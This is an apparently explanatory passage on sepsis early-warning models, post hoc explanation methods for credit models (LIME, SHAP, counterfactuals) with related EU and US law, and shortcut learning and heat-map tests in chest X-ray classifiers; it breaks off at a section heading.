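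The threshold that detected 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could easily get far more alerts or detect far fewer cases than it expected.

Epic's second version also has a simple form of abstention. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores made without a blood count because they are unreliable. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. Such a rule makes the remaining scores more reliable, but the Michigan test left out the excluded patients, which made the system look more useful than it is.

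COMPOSER's advantage over the first version of Epic's model also depended on the department. In intensive care in San Diego, COMPOSER had 0.029 false alarms per patient-hour and Epic's had 0.132. In the emergency departments, where the hospital later introduced COMPOSER, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.047 and 0.05. COMPOSER had a much higher AUROC there, but a larger share of Epic's alerts were correct (35.9% against 20.8%).

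### Other evidence from patients

Better predictions save lives only if staff act on them and the patient benefits from earlier treatment. Most sepsis models have never been tested to see whether they save lives. The best-known study to test this examined TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. As Boussina and colleagues summarise it, Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that patients at five sites had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. Adams and colleagues did not randomise either. Clinicians may confirm alerts more readily when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, each of which could improve outcomes without the software.

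Two small randomised studies suggest that sepsis alarms can help patients. One, with 142 patients in intensive care, found lower mortality and shorter stays with a machine learning alarm. The other, at a single hospital, found that patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff saw the score from Epic's model. The second result is a reason not to judge an alarm by its AUROC alone, since even a mediocre model may help if it brings a doctor to the bedside sooner.

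### A language model for borderline scores

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to COMPOSER in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. It reads the notes that doctors write about a patient, which COMPOSER does not use. If the risk score is 0.75 or higher, the system raises an alarm as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, the system takes these steps:

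1. The language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, confusion or chest pain, and gives a short justification for each answer. It does this three times for each sign, and the majority answer counts.
2. A calculator estimates how well the signs fit severe sepsis and 18 illnesses that can resemble it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.
3. The system raises an alarm if sepsis is among the five most likely illnesses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

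The calculator uses Bayes' rule and treats the signs as independent of each other for a given illness $D$:

$$P(D \mid \text{signs}) \propto P(D)\prod_i P(\text{sign}_i \mid D).$$

In an invented example, 20% of patients have sepsis and 20% have heart failure. Fever occurs in 70% of sepsis cases and 10% of heart failure cases, and low blood pressure occurs in 50% and 30%, respectively. For a patient with both signs, the score is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07 for sepsis and 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006 for heart failure, so sepsis is about 12 times as likely.

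The language model and conformal prediction address different kinds of uncertainty. A score of 0.6 means that the patient passed the familiarity check but COMPOSER's prediction is uncertain. Patients who fail the check get no score, so the language model never reads their notes.

In a live test on 754 emergency patients in 2024, the addition raised the positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2%. The detection rate stayed at 70.8%, and false alarms fell from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient-hour. Asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, detecting only 34.4% of cases in an earlier test on stored records, with a positive predictive value of 35.1%.

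The 58.2% is probably too high, because the researchers counted correct and false alarms by different rules. An alarm counted as correct if sepsis ranked among the top five illnesses for a patient who had it, but as false only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who did not. In practice, a nurse would also get alarms when sepsis ranked second to fifth for patients without it. A simpler version, which estimated only the likelihood of sepsis and so did not rank illnesses, reached 36.3%. The true benefit may lie between the two.

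Two physicians from the research team also reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that in 31 of them the patient had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so many of the false alarms might still have been useful. The system showed no alerts to staff during the live test, so the test could not measure whether the alerts would improve patient outcomes.

### A trial of feedback to doctors

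In 2024 Boussina and colleagues called for randomised trials of the alarm at several hospitals. The San Diego group has since published a randomised trial on sepsis, but it tested feedback to doctors rather than the alarm. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) report on a language model that checked patients' records at discharge to assess whether their care had met SEP-1, a federal standard for treating severe sepsis. They randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors either to get feedback from these checks or to continue as usual.

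The doctors with feedback met the standard for 82.9% of their patients, and the others for 70.1%. Neither 30-day mortality nor admissions to intensive care differed significantly, but with only 301 patients the trial could have missed a substantial effect on deaths. The groups differed most on the required infusion of fluids, a part of the standard that depends heavily on documentation, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care.

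The doctors also knew which group they were in. One physician who rated the trial noted that this could have influenced which patients the doctors took on, and that the groups were uneven, with 180 and 121 patients. According to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2026), the researchers first submitted the trial for registration in April 2026, nine months after it ended, so the entry can't show that they chose their measures of success in advance.

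## A refused loan: feature scores, counterfactuals and the right to an explanation

A nurse who doubts the reasons in a sepsis alert can examine the patient. A rejected loan applicant has no such check, because both the decision and the reasons for it come from the bank. The applicant may want to know whether the bank had the right data, and what they would have to change before applying again.

An invented applicant earns €32,000 a year and has debts of €18,000. To keep the arithmetic short, the bank's model uses only these two features. It gives her an approval probability of 0.35, below the 0.50 the bank requires. Real credit models use many more features, and when one is a neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, nobody can work out the reasons for its decision by reading it. The bank then has to compute them with a post hoc method.

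### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model that only has to imitate the bank's model for people like her. It needs no access to the inside of the bank's model:

1. Invent a few thousand applicants by randomly varying her income and debts.
2. Run the bank's model $f$ on each of them.
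3. Give each invented applicant $z$ a weight $\pi(z)$ that shrinks with the distance $d$ from her, typically $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, which keeps the number of features small. With income and debts in thousands of euros, the result might be

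$$g = 0.35 + 0.01\,(\text{income} - 32) - 0.02\,(\text{debts} - 18).$$

Near her situation, then, €1,000 less debt adds about two percentage points to the approval probability, and €1,000 more income adds about one.

These weights depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose that in a different model, debts had no effect except for a jump in approval at €15,000. If the invented applicants all had debts within €1,000 of hers, debts would seem to have no effect. If their debts ranged up to €10,000 in each direction, debts would seem to matter a lot. The model doesn't determine which width is right. Because LIME draws its invented applicants at random, two runs can also give somewhat different weights.

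### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, measures how far each feature moved the output away from an average. It borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from knowing only the features in the set $S$. The score of feature $i$ is

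$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the expected output when someone who already knows the features in $S$ also learns feature $i$. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the average change in the expected output from learning $i$ when someone learns the features one at a time in random order.

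The expected output for the applicant is 0.50 without either feature, which is the average over all applicants. It is 0.60 with her income alone, 0.30 with her debts alone and 0.35 with both.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25 |
| Debts first | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average | +0.075 | −0.225 |

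The two scores add up to −0.15, the change from 0.50 to 0.35. This property is called completeness. Shapley values are also linear: if a model is the sum of two simpler models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. Shapley proved that no other formula has both properties and also gives equal scores to interchangeable features and zero to features that never change the model's output.

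With 20 features there are more than a million sets $S$, so SHAP usually estimates the scores from a sample of them, although a fast exact method exists for decision trees. The scores also depend on how the software handles unknown features. To get the 0.30, it can combine her debts with the incomes of many other applicants and average the outputs, but some of these combinations may describe people who could not exist. It can instead average only over real applicants with similar debts, but then a feature the model never uses can get a score. For example, if postcodes are correlated with incomes, learning her postcode changes the expected output.

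### The same refusal against another baseline

The 0.50 came from all applicants. The bank could just as reasonably compare her with the people it barely approved, who in this example have higher incomes and larger debts than the average applicant.

| Expected output | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants just approved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.53 |
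| Debts only | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Score of income** | +0.075 | −0.03 |
| **Score of debts** | −0.225 | −0.17 |

Her income counts in her favour in one column and against her in the other, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both columns are correct, because she earns more than most applicants but less than those who narrowly got a loan. A score is therefore close to meaningless without its baseline, and an applicant who reads "income: +0.075" cannot tell which comparison the bank made.

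### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant may not care how the bank divides 0.15 between two features if what she wants is a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to give people like her a counterfactual explanation, such as "with debts of €10,500, you would have been approved". To find one, a program searches for the input $x'$ that is closest to her data $x$ and changes the decision. In simplified form it solves

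$$\min_{x'} \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{m_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 0.5,$$

where $m_k$ is the typical spread of feature $k$ among applicants. Dividing by the spread makes euros comparable with years or numbers of credit cards.

Suppose LIME's formula for her also holds further from her current application. She needs another 0.15 and could get it in many ways. The last column below assumes a typical spread of €20,000 for incomes and €5,000 for debts.

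| Change | Total change in euros | Distance in spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Debts down to €10,500 | 7,500 | 1.50 |
| Debts down to €12,500 and income up to €36,000 | 9,500 | 1.30 |
| Income up to €47,000 | 15,000 | 0.75 |

The nearest successful application has lower debts if distance is measured in euros, but a higher income if it is measured in units of each feature's spread. The second answer is hardly useful to the applicant, since few people can raise their income by almost half, while many could pay off €7,500 over time. Some programs return several counterfactuals so that applicants can choose.

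A search that uses only distances can also suggest impossible changes, such as being five years younger or never having missed a payment. In 2019, Ustun, Spangher and Liu published a method that searches only among changes a person can make, and can prove for some applicants that no such change would lead to approval. Somebody still has to specify which features people can change and what else changes with them. The applicant may make the suggested change and still be refused, because she paid off her debts from savings that the model also uses, or because the bank has since replaced the model.

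The bank can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed data, which makes it more reliable than a feature score in one respect. But a correct counterfactual can still leave out the most objectionable part of the decision. Suppose the bank approved men with her income if their debts were no more than €12,000, but women only if theirs were no more than €10,500. The advice to reduce her debts to €10,500 would be correct but would not reveal the discrimination. To find it, someone would have to take an application with debts between the two limits, change only the applicant's sex and run the model again.

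### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods in 2022, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data ranging from credit records to photographs. Their measures included how many of the top features two methods shared and whether those features had the same rank and sign. If one method ranks debts, income and age highest, and another ranks debts, length of employment and income highest, they share two of their top three features but agree on the rank of only one. The methods often disagreed in these ways. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists. Most had encountered such disagreements at work, and they generally resolved them by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

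The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that this has not become easier. Of its 34 researchers and practitioners, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project, and between them they named 16 techniques. Asked why they chose a method, 52.9% cited easy implementation or good documentation and 47.1% cited popularity, compared with 29.4% who cited rigorous research. More than three-quarters had found explanations at least moderately helpful, but 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so it is hard to tell how reliable the helpfulness ratings are.

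Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. LIME gives the applicant's income a positive weight because more income would help her. SHAP gives it a score of −0.03 when the baseline is people who were just approved, because they earn more than she does. These results are compatible, and the bank could report both. Reporting only one is a problem because the bank can choose among 16 techniques, and set the baseline or neighbourhood for many of them, to get the most convenient reasons without stating anything false.

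### A model built to show harmless reasons

LIME and the usual versions of SHAP run the model on invented applicants, and many of these look odd, like a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 how a dishonest bank could exploit this:

1. Write the rule the bank really wants, for example one that refuses every woman.
2. Write a harmless rule, for example one that looks only at income.
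3. Train a detector to separate real applications from the invented ones that the explanation method produces.
4. Use the discriminatory rule whenever the detector classifies an input as real, and the harmless rule otherwise.

Step 3 uses OOD detection for a purpose its inventors did not intend. The model refuses every real woman, while the explanation method mostly receives outputs from the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues tested this on credit and criminal justice data, with hidden rules that depended only on gender or race. LIME almost never ranked the sensitive feature first in these tests. SHAP was harder to fool completely.

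The attack shows what is possible, but there is no sign in this work that a lender has ever tried it. It can fail if an auditor uses only realistic applications, such as real ones with a single plausible change, because the detector then has little to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Slack and colleagues later built models that manipulate counterfactuals as well. The required changes looked equally demanding for two groups of people, but a tiny alteration of the starting data revealed much easier ones for the favoured group. Even an honest bank could, in principle, give misleading reasons if it chose its model badly.

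### What the attribution theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in 2024 that scores like SHAP's can fail to show whether slightly lower debts would help the applicant, which is what they most want to know.

Suppose two banks each use a model whose only feature is debts. Both models have an average output of 0.50 and an output of 0.35 at €18,000. By completeness, the single feature has to account for the whole difference, so debts get a score of −0.15 in both models. Cutting debts to €17,000 raises the output to 0.37 in one model but lowers it to 0.33 in the other, which has a small irregularity at that point. An applicant would therefore need opposite advice at the two banks, even though the scores are identical.

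Linearity extends this to models with many features, because one can build such models by adding up one-feature models. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP is. So is integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks.
- The family of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near one applicant can change while its average stays the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
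- The person who has to answer the question sees the scores but cannot run the model.

Under these conditions, no rule for inferring the model's behaviour near the applicant from the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. This includes the natural rule that a negative score for debts means she should reduce them.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee, which is a high standard, and it does not show that real credit models are full of such irregularities. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, where complete and linear methods often performed close to guessing on questions of this kind, but these methods may well do better on a smooth credit model with a handful of features. The scores also remain correct for their defined purpose, which is to divide the difference from the average among the features.

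The theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME's weights do not have to add up to the difference from an average, and a narrow neighbourhood lets it measure the slope directly. LIME can still be unreliable if its neighbourhood is too wide. A lender can also avoid the problem by training its model so that lower debts never reduce the approval probability, which rules out the second bank's model. And anyone who can run the model can try €17,000. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out, as a counterfactual search does.

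### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should build models people can understand instead of trying to explain ones they can't. An explanation of a complex model can't match it in every case, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. If the explanation matches the model for 90% of applicants, one in ten gets reasons that don't fit the decision, and nobody can tell which applicants those are.

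A readable credit model can be a table of points. Suppose an income between €30,000 and €40,000 earns 20 points, debts over €15,000 earn 10, debts between €10,000 and €15,000 earn 25, and a loan requires 45. An applicant with that income and debts over €15,000 has 30 points, so she is refused. She can see from the table that she would qualify with debts just below €15,000. She can also check the addition herself, and the explanation doesn't depend on a baseline or neighbourhood.

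Rudin disputes the usual objection that such models predict less well. She argues that for data in tables with meaningful columns, the difference is generally small or absent. Many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. Her best example is a 2018 competition in which FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, asked entrants to explain a complex model of repayment on home-equity credit. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that came within about one percentage point of the best complex models' accuracy.

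For a bank with a million applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy could mean 10,000 more wrong predictions, some of them loans to people who then can't repay. The competition data also favoured simple models, because experts had already condensed credit histories into a few informative columns, one of which was itself a summary risk score whose calculation nobody could inspect. But a model whose reasons are visible makes it easier to find errors in the data, and correcting them could improve accuracy by more than a percentage point. For a loan decision, the burden of proof should probably lie with the bank that wants the complex model. Rudin's argument is weaker for raw images or text, where individual inputs mean nothing by themselves.

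A bank also has a commercial reason to avoid readable models, because anyone who sees the table of points can copy it or arrange their finances to fit it. This conflict between explanation and secrecy brought a credit score before the EU's highest court.

### The right to an explanation in EU data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest on automated processing alone and affect them significantly. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

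For years lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to have decisions about them explained. The regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who later proposed counterfactual explanations, were among those who argued that no such right existed.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company relied on trade secrecy. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in her score. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, there were clear signs that the information the company gave her was false. That information,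 which included a score, showed very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling had led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

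The CJEU held that she has "a genuine right to an explanation", but it did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. The explanation must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, so that she can understand the reasons for the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, and it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

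That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual. A bank could probably satisfy the judgment with a plain list of the data it used, a statement of how each item counted, and one or two counterfactuals the applicant could act on. A counterfactual alone would leave out most of the data. SHAP scores could help explain how each item counted, provided the bank names the baseline and puts the numbers into words. The words "actually applied" are a problem for every post hoc method, though, because a formula like LIME's only imitates the bank's procedure. A table of points fits the wording most easily because it is the procedure itself, but the bank would still have to explain the table rather than just send it.

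A company that considers the information a trade secret must still hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant gets to see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the expert's list of comparable scores. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, like Austria's, generally deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

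This arrangement may affect the quality of explanations more than the rules on their content do. An applicant can't test whether the reasons in a letter are the real ones. An authority with access to the model could run real applications through it, change one item at a time, and so detect both an honest mistake and a trick like the one Slack and colleagues devised. But this is only useful if the authority has people who can do the work, and if it tests the running model as well as reading the documents.

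### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply to a bank whose staff sign off on the model's recommendations. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, except those that detect fraud.

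It is less clear when the right begins. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments that the European Union adopted that summer moved the high-risk rules for credit and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, but did not change Article 86, which is in another part of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act in general still applies from August 2026. On its wording, the right already exists, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies a credit model as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then, and it seems safer to predict that the right will not cover credit models before that date.

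Even after that date, many applicants may have to wait. If a high-risk system was already in use before the high-risk rules apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps its old model could therefore remain exempt for a long time.

Courts have received their first questions about Article 86. In case C-806/24, a Bulgarian dispute between the telecom company Yettel and a customer, a Sofia court has asked how far the customer's right extends (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). According to Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the questions include whether a court can order a company to produce its source code and whether a consumer can demand review by a human, possibly a judge.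 Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, counted two pending cases that May and thought neither could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

None of the methods above covers everything the article requires. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals describe the model's output, but a bank must also explain how its staff used it. If a clerk approved every refusal the model recommended, the bank should tell the applicant, who could not learn this from feature scores. A short list of the most important features, from either a table of points or SHAP, would probably be enough to explain the main elements of the decision.

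### Reasons on a US refusal notice

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they could use SHAP to compute them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons specifically. They may not just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or the lender's internal standards. The notice typically lists up to four reasons, such as "balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits".

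The regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the result, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if she can't tell whether hers was too long or too short. A refused applicant in the US therefore has a firm right to a list of reasons, but a weaker right than a European applicant to an explanation of them.

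Feature scores suit this format best, but LIME's weights are a poor basis for the list because they measure how the output would change, not what held this applicant back. LIME may give a late payment a very large weight even for an applicant who has never been late. A counterfactual could break the rule, because the nearest one in the earlier example mentions only income, although debts were the principal reason for the refusal.

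For a points table, the interpretation suggests listing the factors on which the applicant's points were furthest below the average, either of people whose total was at or slightly above the passing score or of all applicants. When a model adds up points, a feature's Shapley value is its points minus the average points in the comparison group, so this method ranks features by their Shapley values, with a choice of two baselines. For the refused applicant, debts rank first with either baseline. Her income is a second reason only if the bank compares her with people who narrowly passed.

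## A chest X-ray classifier and its heat maps

A loan model works with named items such as income and debts, but a chest X-ray scaled down to 224 by 224 pixels consists of 50,176 brightness values, none of which means anything to a doctor on its own. Explanations of image classifiers are therefore usually heat maps, which colour each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP can produce these maps if the user first groups the pixels into patches, but most methods for images use the network's gradients.

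In two well-known studies, chest X-ray classifiers had learned shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A doctor who sees colour over a cloudy patch of lung on a heat map will probably conclude that the classifier found the disease there, but the classifier may have relied on a shortcut.

### A pneumonia detector that could recognise the hospital

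In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one type of network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on new images from all three sources. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

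| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network reached 0.931 on the pooled images (last row), but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the same images when each hospital was scored separately. The pooled score is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In the pooled test, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient, without using the image, has an AUROC of 0.861.

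A network can only use this rule if it can tell the hospitals apart, so Zech and colleagues trained one to do that. It correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and from Mount Sinai. Another network told images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards apart from those from its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

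The best evidence that the pneumonia network used an image's hospital of origin to make predictions comes from an experiment that varied only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network reached an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the rise at Mount Sinai and NIH is far too large to be chance.

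In the first table, though, the network did no worse in Indiana when trained on both hospitals than when trained on one. The main harm was that anyone who relied on the 0.931 figure would have overestimated how well the network would work elsewhere.

Zech and colleagues also drew heat maps for the network that recognised hospitals. These highlighted the corner of the image, where technicians place a metal marker to show the left or right side. Covering the marker would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital. The maps divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

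### COVID-19 and marks outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt such a network from similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, and the negatives came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sets of images therefore predicted the label perfectly.

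The network did well on new images from these sources, but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only the Spanish patients for whom a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, so mild cases with clear lungs did not explain it.

Heat maps suggested which parts of the X-rays the network was using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the side markers, arrows left over from published figures, the image edges and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images so that they looked positive, and vice versa. It changed how cloudy the lungs were, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders.

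To check the maps, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four produced a larger rise and none produced a larger fall. The swap test gives much stronger evidence than a heat map because it changes the suspected feature and measures the result, although these numbers come from one pair of images.

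DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from signs of the disease, which goes somewhat beyond their measurements. Half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals. Some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, could account for part of the other half, but the measurements don't show how large that part was. These possible shortcuts still matter because a test at another hospital cannot reveal a shortcut that also works there.

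Later researchers built networks to detect particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a widely used public collection assembled by computer scientists. The same check found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, because these networks detect only the kinds they were built to find.

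### Three ways to make a heat map

The simplest heat map shows how much the score $f_c$ for class $c$ would change if each pixel $x_i$ became slightly brighter:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The computer gets all these gradients in one backward pass through the network. The maps tend to be speckled, and they can miss the main reason for a decision. Suppose the pneumonia score rises with the amount of cloudiness $u$ in the lung until $u = 1$ and then stays level, so that $f = \min(u, 1)$. For a patient with $u = 2$, a small change in cloudiness doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though cloudiness is the only reason the score is high.

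Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In the type of network used in both X-ray studies, this layer contains about a thousand feature maps $A^k$, each a grid of 7 by 7 values that record where the network found some pattern. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, its average gradient, and adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

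With two feature maps and weights of 2 and −1, a cell with the values 3 and 1 gets 5. A cell with the values 1 and 4 gets −2, which Grad-CAM sets to zero, so the heat map doesn't show evidence against the diagnosis. The software then stretches the 49 cells over the image. Each covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule. A cell's values also depend on a much larger area of the image than the cell covers.

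Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in the same year, solves the problem of the level score. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, moves gradually to the real image and averages the gradients along the way:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the cloudiness example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the result is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole score. Like SHAP's scores, the values always add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline.

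The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for the refused loan. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. Air looks dark on a normal X-ray, so the method gives low scores to the dark gap that air leaves beside a collapsed lung, even if the network relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues used an extension called expected gradients, which averages the result over many baseline images. Their baselines were X-rays without COVID-19.

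### Testing a map against the model

Researchers rarely know which pixels a network used, so they have to test heat maps indirectly. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, hardly changed while the upper layers became random, and they looked much like the output of a program that traces edges. Passing this test shows that a map depends on the weights, but it doesn't show that the map highlights the right places.

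Deletion tests check the places. A common version works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small blocks and rank them by their values in the heat map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked block with random pixels and run the network again.
3. Continue with the next block, and record the score after each of $L$ steps.
4. Average the fall from the original score:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

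where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. If the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is $(0 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 0.35$. A good map should produce a larger number than a random order does.

However, real chest X-rays don't contain squares of random pixels, so the altered image is out-of-distribution. The score may fall because the network handles unfamiliar input poorly, rather than because the square hides evidence.

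In 2019, Hooker and colleagues tried to remove this confusion with a test called remove and retrain. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the drop can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. On ordinary photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. Even after 90% of pixels were deleted at random, retrained networks still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% for complete images.

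But retraining replaces the model that the map was supposed to explain. Suppose a heat map correctly shows that a classifier relies on the metal marker. A new network trained on images without the marker may be almost as accurate, because it can recognise the hospital from dozens of other regions. The map would then fail the test despite being correct.

### Heat maps and radiologists

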